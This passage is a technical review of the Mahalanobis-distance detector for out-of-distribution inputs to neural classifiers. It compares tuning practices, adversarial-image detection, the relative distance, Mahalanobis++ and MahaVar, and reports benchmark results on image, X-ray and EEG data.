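The bare Mahalanobis score did 32 percentage points worse than ODIN. That comparison is a little unfair, since ODIN's nudge and temperature were chosen using SVHN images, while the bare score had nothing to tune. The bare score did 22 points better than the maximum softmax probability, which also has nothing to tune. Replacing the probability with a distance accounted for only about a third of the improvement from 32.5% to 96.4%. The rest came from the nudge and the extra layers.

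The full detector had the highest TNR in all eighteen combinations that Lee and colleagues tried, which covered two types of network, three training datasets and three OOD datasets for each training dataset. The gain was largest for networks trained on CIFAR-100. With the ResNet, the TNR on LSUN, a dataset of scenes, was 90.9%, compared with 45.6% for ODIN. All of these OOD datasets differ fairly clearly from the training images, and the detector did much worse in later tests on images that resemble the training classes.

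A detector with a TNR of 96.4% can still raise many false alarms if OOD inputs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the detector catches about 96 of them. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, or 495, so about five out of six alarms are false.

### Tuning without OOD examples

The detector had a considerable advantage in these tests because Lee and colleagues had tuned it on images from the same dataset it was supposed to detect. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, describes this practice as tuning on test samples. Lee and colleagues report that they kept the tuning images separate from the test images. But a detector tuned on 1,000 images of house numbers has still been fitted to how they appear at each layer, and someone who deploys a detector usually does not know what kinds of OOD inputs it will receive.

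Lee and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the tests, this time tuning both detectors on a substitute for the OOD images. They made the substitute by altering in-distribution images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the classifier's error. The table gives the TNR at 95% TPR for some of the combinations.

| Network and training data | OOD data | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD images | Mahalanobis, tuned on altered images | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | ODIN, tuned on altered images |
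|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% | 86.6% | 40.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 12.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% | 45.6% | 31.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8% | 89.6% | 86.2% | 70.5% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.5% | 62.2% | 70.6% | 39.8% |

Lee and colleagues wrote in their introduction that the method can be tuned in this way "while maintaining its performance", which is true of some rows and plainly false of others. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detector went from catching 92% of the SVHN house numbers to missing most of them. They also wrote that their detector tuned without OOD images beats ODIN tuned with them. This holds for the TNR in fifteen of the eighteen combinations, and the three exceptions all have SVHN as the OOD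 dataset.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, found much the same with a different substitute for OOD images. They used only in-distribution images, giving all layers equal weight and choosing the ε that gave those images the highest average score. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the TNR on SVHN was 43.3%, about half of the 82.5% that Lee and colleagues had reported. For one trained on CIFAR-10, it was 90.6%, almost the same as the earlier 90.8%. Tuning on OOD images therefore sometimes makes a large difference and sometimes almost none, and it is hard to know in advance which.

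Using a single layer instead of combining several can be worse. Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks Using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, kept the nudge but used only one layer. On a dataset of clothing images, their detector completely failed to recognise random noise as strange. Hsu and colleagues' equally weighted version, which used several layers, caught all the noise images in its tests. The networks and datasets also differed, so the number of layers may not fully explain the difference in results.

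Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argued in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* that results are too optimistic when the same two datasets are used for both tuning and testing. They proposed using three datasets: one in-distribution, one OOD for tuning and a different OOD one for testing. *OpenOOD v1.5* likewise sets aside separate validation images. Someone still has to choose which images to tune on, and Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that this choice can change the ranking of current detectors. They suggest leaving a few classes out of the training data, training a new network on the rest and using the omitted classes as OOD examples. This requires no outside data, but it involves training several extra networks.

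Many recent papers avoid the problem by leaving out the parts that need tuning. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) and *MahaVar* (2026) define the Mahalanobis detector as the distance to the nearest class mean with a tied covariance matrix, without a nudge or layer weights. *TrustMix* (2026) uses several layers but takes a plain average of their distances. It therefore helps to check which version "Mahalanobis" refers to in a recent table of results, because the bare score performed worse than ODIN in 2018.

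### Adversarial images

Lee and colleagues also used the detector to find adversarial images, which an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier err. Such images are not OOD in the ordinary sense, since a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Lee and colleagues hoped that the feature vectors of these images would still lie unusually far from the class means.

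The strongest competing method was local intrinsic dimensionality, from *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018). It estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around an input by comparing the input's distances to its nearest neighbours among ordinary examples. Of the four attacks Lee's team tried, the Carlini-Wagner attack was often the hardest to detect. It searches for a very small change that is enough to fool the classifier, and it reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet from 93.7% to zero. On this network, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 95.8% against the attack, compared with 82.2% for local intrinsic dimensionality. (The introduction to Lee's paper presents this result as a TNR, but the table of results gives AUROCs.) Over all the networks, datasets and attacks, the Mahalanobis detector performed best in 23 of 24 comparisons.

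In these comparisons, the logistic regression was trained on images made with the same attack as the test images. When it was trained only on images made with the fast gradient sign method, the AUROC was still 93.9% against Carlini-Wagner images, but it fell from 91.6% to 78.1% against images from another attack, DeepFool.

The attacks were designed only to fool the classifier, so the results are limited as evidence of security. An attacker who knows about the detector will try to deceive it too, and a detector that has never been tested against such an attempt may fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls tests against attackers who do not adapt to the defence "of very limited utility", and notes that the evaluations of most published defences were quickly shown to be inadequate. Lee and colleagues included a small test with images designed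 to have a low Mahalanobis distance, and the detector still distinguished them from CIFAR-10 photographs. But those images looked like random noise, and the test did not cover the more worrying case of an ordinary photograph altered slightly to deceive both the classifier and the detector.

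## When the detector fails and what to change

The plain detector, without the nudge or the layer weights, no longer compares well in recent benchmarks. *MahaVar* reports that its average AUROC for a network trained on CIFAR-100 was 66.9%, against 78.7% for the maximum softmax probability. For three networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, the plain detector averaged 80.2% and the softmax baseline 80.8%. In 2018 the same plain distance had beaten the softmax baseline on house numbers. The results behind these averages differ widely between networks and between kinds of OOD input, which helps to explain the failures.

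### What the distance responds to

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted the assumption that all classes share a covariance matrix. The last layer of a classifier multiplies the feature vector by a set of weights for each class, so the feature vectors of a class tend to spread along a ray from the origin. Clouds stretched along different rays do not have the same covariance matrix. Yet the detector worked, and to find out why, they split the distance into its principal directions:

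D² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_p²/λ_p

Here yᵢ is the input's deviation from the mean along the i-th principal direction, and λᵢ is the variance of the training data in that direction. A deviation of a given size therefore adds most to D² in the directions where the training data vary least.

They took the 512 features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and ordered the principal directions by variance. A classifier that used only the first 9 directions was right 94.1% of the time, the same as one that used all 512. One that used the other 503 was right only 20.5% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. For detecting SVHN house numbers the order of usefulness was reversed, as these AUROCs show:

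| Directions included in the distance | Tied covariance, nearest class mean | One covariance matrix and one mean, ignoring class labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92% | 93.92% |
| First 9 | 88.09% | not reported |
| Other 503 | 94.05% | 93.94% |

The two columns have slightly different principal directions, and the classification test used those of the right-hand column. In both columns, the directions that are nearly useless for classification detect house numbers as well as the complete distance does. Ignoring the class labels does not worsen detection either. So the detector depends on OOD inputs deviating more than ordinary ones in directions where the training data hardly vary, not on the classes being Gaussian with a common covariance matrix.

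This also suggests combining the distance with ODIN, which relies on the class scores. Kamoi and Kobayashi took a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested detection on TinyImageNet images that were not used for tuning. The AUROC was 68.2% for ODIN, 71.9% for the original Mahalanobis detector and 86.3% for ODIN combined with the distance that ignores class labels.

### Near-OOD inputs pass as ordinary

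CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar-looking photographs and differ mainly in what they depict, whereas house numbers look nothing like either. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD dataset. The CIFAR-10 images deviated more than the CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but about equally in the rest. The distance that ignores class labels, which had worked very well on house numbers, had an AUROC of 52.9%, barely better than guessing.

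The uninformative directions hurt detection because their random variation adds up. Ren and colleagues simulated two classes with 1,024 independent features, only the first of which differed between the classes. The OOD inputs lay eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean on that feature and were ordinary on the other 1,023. This deviation adds 64 to D². But the D² of ordinary inputs, a sum of 1,024 squared deviations, has a standard deviation of about 45, so the two groups overlap and the AUROC was only 83%.

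Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a second squared distance:

relative distance to class c = D_c² − D₀²

D₀² is the squared distance from the mean of all the training data, computed with the overall covariance matrix, which ignores class labels. The detector uses the smallest relative distance over all classes. A direction in which the classes do not differ adds the same amount to the class distance and to D₀², so its contribution cancels when D₀² is subtracted. In the simulation, using the relative distance raised the AUROC to 100%.

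A smaller example shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose two equally common classes have means of −3 and 3 on one feature, with a variance of 1 within each class. The feature's overall variance is 10, because the difference between the means adds 9. On a second feature, both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01.

| Input | D² from nearest class mean | D₀² | Relative distance |
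|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, (3.2, 0.3) | 9.04 | 10.02 | −0.98 |
| Near-OOD, (0.5, 0) | 6.25 | 0.03 | 6.22 |
| Far-OOD, (3, 1) | 100 | 100.90 | −0.90 |

The familiar input belongs to the second class but lies three standard deviations from the mean on the second feature, so the plain distance ranks it as more unusual than the near-OOD input between the classes. The relative distance ranks these two correctly. But it also cancels the far-OOD input's deviation on the second feature, which is ten standard deviations, so that input now looks almost as ordinary as the familiar one.

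How much cancels depends on the number of classes. The overall covariance matrix is the tied covariance plus the scatter of the class means. C means can differ in at most C − 1 directions, so the relative distance depends on at most C − 1 weighted sums of the features. It loses little with 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, but with ten classes and 512 features it keeps only nine sums and loses most of the information used to detect the house numbers.

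Published far-OOD results on ImageNet are mixed, as expected. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 networks on five OOD datasets, two of them near-OOD. The table gives the TNR at 95% TPR for two networks with 1,024 features each.

| OOD dataset | ConvNeXtV2, plain | ConvNeXtV2, relative | SwinV2, plain | SwinV2, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO (near) | 69.7% | 71.9% | 41.8% | 51.8% |
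| SSB-hard (near) | 46.2% | 45.4% | 18.6% | 26.0% |
| Textures (far) | 69.6% | 66.8% | 58.5% | 60.3% |
| OpenImages-O (far) | 90.6% | 88.3% | 76.8% | 80.7% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 98.6% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% |

The trade-off is small in ConvNeXtV2 and absent in SwinV2. Three standard ResNets did 7 to 13 points worse with the relative distance, averaged over the five datasets. They have 2,048 features and so lose about half the directions, which fits the explanation. But some vision transformers with only 768 features also did worse, so the explanation must be incomplete. Over all 44 networks, the relative distance was only slightly better, at 58.2% against 57.5%.

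The gains Ren and colleagues found with the relative distance also depended on the network. For networks trained from scratch, the AUROC rose from 74.9% to 81.0% with CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, and from 53.1% to 69.0% on DNA sequences from bacteria absent from the training classes. The maximum softmax probability reached 80.1% and 66.5% on the same tasks, so most of the improvement only closed the gap with that baseline. With BERT, a pretrained language model, the AUROC for detecting requests outside a dialogue system's known categories rose from 75.5% to 92.0%. But after fine-tuning on the known categories, the plain distance reached 97.9% and the relative distance 97.6%. A fine-tuned vision transformer also did slightly worse with the relative distance on both CIFAR tasks. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative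 directions.

Another remedy is to leave out the directions with the least variance. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) does this for three versions of CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, without fine-tuning them. A model trained on a wide range of images has many features that barely vary within a particular dataset, and dividing by their near-zero variances magnifies noise. ReMaD keeps the highest-variance directions that together account for 95% or 99% of the total variance, depending on how quickly the variances fall off. With ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset, the average AUROC of one CLIP model rose from 82.8% to 90.6% on far-OOD images, but only from 73.9% to 75.9% on near-OOD images.

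Kamoi and Kobayashi found the low-variance directions very useful, but their network had been trained on the dataset that supplied the ordinary images, and Bolluyt and Comaniciu's had not. That difference may explain the apparent contradiction between their results. Whether those directions carry signal or noise has to be checked for each network.

Other recent remedies adjust the Mahalanobis distance or combine it with another score. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically, which raised the average AUROC in four near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) add a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the combination had a near-OOD AUROC of 91.1%, compared with 90.6% for nearest neighbours alone, so the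 Mahalanobis distance contributed little there.

### Results vary from one network to another

A more accurate classifier can be a worse detector. SwinV2 classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but with the plain distance it detected only 41.8% of the OOD images in NINCO. An older vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy detected 68.7%. Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors (the square root of the sum of their squared entries).

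If the features of each class were Gaussian with a common covariance matrix, the vectors in a class would all have nearly the same length, because random deviations average out in a thousand dimensions. In SwinV2 the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were OOD. The detector missed more OOD images when Müller and Hein shortened the images' feature vectors, and fewer when they lengthened them.

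The detector can miss unusual inputs whose feature vectors are short. As a feature vector shrinks towards zero, its D² from a class approaches μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, whatever its direction. If this value is below the threshold for any class, the detector accepts all sufficiently short vectors as ordinary. Black or single-coloured images often produce short vectors because they activate the network only weakly, so the detector can accept them even though any person would reject them at once.

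Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its own length before computing anything else:

f̂ = f / ‖f‖

The detector computes the class means and the tied covariance from the rescaled training vectors, and it rescales each new vector in the same way. Rescaling has no setting to tune and requires no OOD images. With rescaling, the detector caught 68.7% of the NINCO images using SwinV2, as many as it caught using the older transformer without rescaling.

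Scaling features to unit length, as Mahalanobis++ does, improved detection in 41 of the 44 networks and raised the average TNR from 57.5% to 65.1%. ViM, the best competing method not based on the Mahalanobis distance, averaged 58.1%. Combining unit length with the relative distance gave 61.1%, which is lower than unit length alone. On 17 sets of synthetic images such as noise and plain colours, the plain distance missed at least a tenth of the images in 5 sets with ConvNeXtV2, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP model. Mahalanobis++ had no such failures with any of the three.

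Two of the three networks that got worse were vision transformers whose feature lengths were already close to the Gaussian prediction. Their TNR fell by about three points. Anyone with access to a network's training features can check for the problem beforehand by plotting the feature lengths.

*MahaVar* adds one more term to Mahalanobis++. An ordinary image tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an OOD image is more often at a middling distance from many. The detector therefore raises an image's score, making it count as more ordinary, in proportion to the variance of its D² values across the classes. These are the average AUROCs on near-OOD and far-OOD datasets together:

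| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.8% | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Mahalanobis, plain | 88.1% | 66.9% | 80.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| MahaVar | 91.1% | 83.8% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from rescaling the vectors. The variance term adds about a point at most, and its weight has to be tuned on validation data. Used alone, it had an AUROC of only 59.9% on ImageNet. It also helped less in a network with fewer features than classes, where the class means cannot all be equally far apart.

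### The best layer depends on the shift

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, measured the distance after every operation in networks that read chest X-rays. They added artificial marks to the images. Grey squares were easiest to detect in the early layers, and white rings at a different depth. Layer weights tuned for one mark worsened detection of the other.

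Real differences gave similar results. The researchers trained a ResNet to recognise fluid around the lungs in patients without medical devices, then showed it X-rays of patients with pacemakers. The AUROC was 57.1% at the last hidden layer, where the distance is usually measured, and 75.1% at the best layer. For another network, trained only on X-rays of men and tested on X-rays of women, the AUROC was 55.6% at the last hidden layer and 72.2% at the best layer, which was not the best layer for pacemakers. These best-layer figures are upper limits, because the researchers needed the OOD images to choose the layer.

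Leaving out the last hidden layer is a simple change that requires no such knowledge. With an equally weighted sum of the distances at each layer, it raised the AUROC for pacemakers from 64.5% to 71.4%. Anthony and Kamnitsas also propose running four separate detectors at different depths and rejecting an image if any of them flags it. With thresholds chosen for the two real tasks together, the four detectors had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of ordinary and OOD images judged correctly) of 71.4%, against 68.1% for one weighted sum. The four-detector result is also an upper limit. In practice, any of the four can raise a false alarm, so each needs a stricter threshold than a single detector would.

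Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, show how much results can vary with the kind of distortion even when the network and layer stay the same. They trained a network to tell normal from abnormal brain recordings (electroencephalograms, or EEGs), then distorted the test recordings in ways that could happen in a hospital. They measured the Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer. The table gives the AUROCs on one of the study's two datasets for this distance, the maximum softmax probability, and Signal in the Noise, a method that uses a separate generative model trained on the recordings without their labels.

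| Distortion | Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sampling rate (200 Hz, not 100 Hz) | 65.4% | 38.3% | 98.9% |
| All channels in random order | 77.5% | 52.6% | 94.2% |
| Different reference electrode | 85.1% | 51.7% | 99.8% |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz weakened | 28.5% | 44.6% | 87.2% |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 54.1% | 51.1% | 99.0% |

For the first three distortions, the distance beat all four other methods that use the classifier. When low frequencies were weakened, it did worse than guessing, and its performance fell further as the filter removed more of the signal. On the second dataset the AUROC fell to 15.3%. The filtered recordings must usually have been closer to the class means than the intact ones. Shorter feature vectors might explain this, as with black images, but Bomatter and Gouk did not test that. Reversing the score would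 correct the detector for this distortion but make it fail on the first three.

### When another detector does better

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 detectors and, for each setting, identifies the group that is statistically indistinguishable from the best. Its main tests use small images, and the training datasets include CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For convolutional networks trained from scratch, detectors based directly on the class scores did best on near-OOD images. On more distant images, the best detectors included some that use the distance to the decision boundary or to nearby training examples. Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on these networks but rarely reached the top group. On fine-tuned vision transformers, it beat the plain distance in 61%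 of comparisons and reached the top group in some near-OOD tests.

On ImageNet, by contrast, Mahalanobis++ was the best detector in 34% of comparisons, more than any other method, while the plain distance was best in 6%. Which method does best still depends on the type of network at this scale. In the tests in *MahaVar*, methods that rescale or prune a network's activations did best on ResNet-50. But one of them, ASH, had an average AUROC of about 23% on two transformers, where MahaVar did best.

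*A Systematic Analysis* tried to predict which detector would suit a network, using the geometry of the training features, such as how tightly each class clusters and how evenly the class means are spread. Predictions learned on one convolutional network worked well on another, but on 47 ImageNet networks the predicted shortlist of detectors did about as well as a random one of the same length. Mahalanobis++ is a reasonable first choice for a large transformer, but the class scores are worth trying first on a small convolutional network.

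### Whether feature distance is the right quantity

A more basic objection applies to every version of the detector. Li and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper, quoted by Bomatter and Gouk, that supervised classifiers "answer the wrong question for OOD detection". Training rewards features that separate the known classes, and the classifier doesn't have to learn any others. A network that uses fur to tell cats from trucks might give a fox the same feature vector as a cat. No score computed from that vector could then distinguish the two animals, even with a perfect estimate of the covariance matrix.

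Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment is a partial answer, since they found that the features contain plenty of information that classification does not need. But this information survives by accident, so it may not include whatever makes the next OOD input unusual. For example, the generative model detected the EEG recordings with weakened high frequencies almost perfectly, while the Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance.

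Missing such an input is sometimes harmless. If a distortion of a familiar input leaves the last feature vector unchanged, the classifier's answer doesn't change either, so a correct answer stays correct. This doesn't apply to the fox, because neither "cat" nor "truck" is correct.

Detecting strange inputs is a separate task from predicting errors. Bomatter and Gouk found that the maximum softmax probability hardly distinguished distorted recordings from intact ones, but it helped predict which intact recordings the classifier would get wrong. When they mixed intact recordings with copies at the wrong sampling rate, the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.5%. Rejecting recordings with a low softmax probability raised accuracy on the rest to only 69.3%. Rejecting those that the generative model flagged raised it to 80.7%, and using both tests raised it to 84.1% but left only 43.7%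 of the recordings classified.
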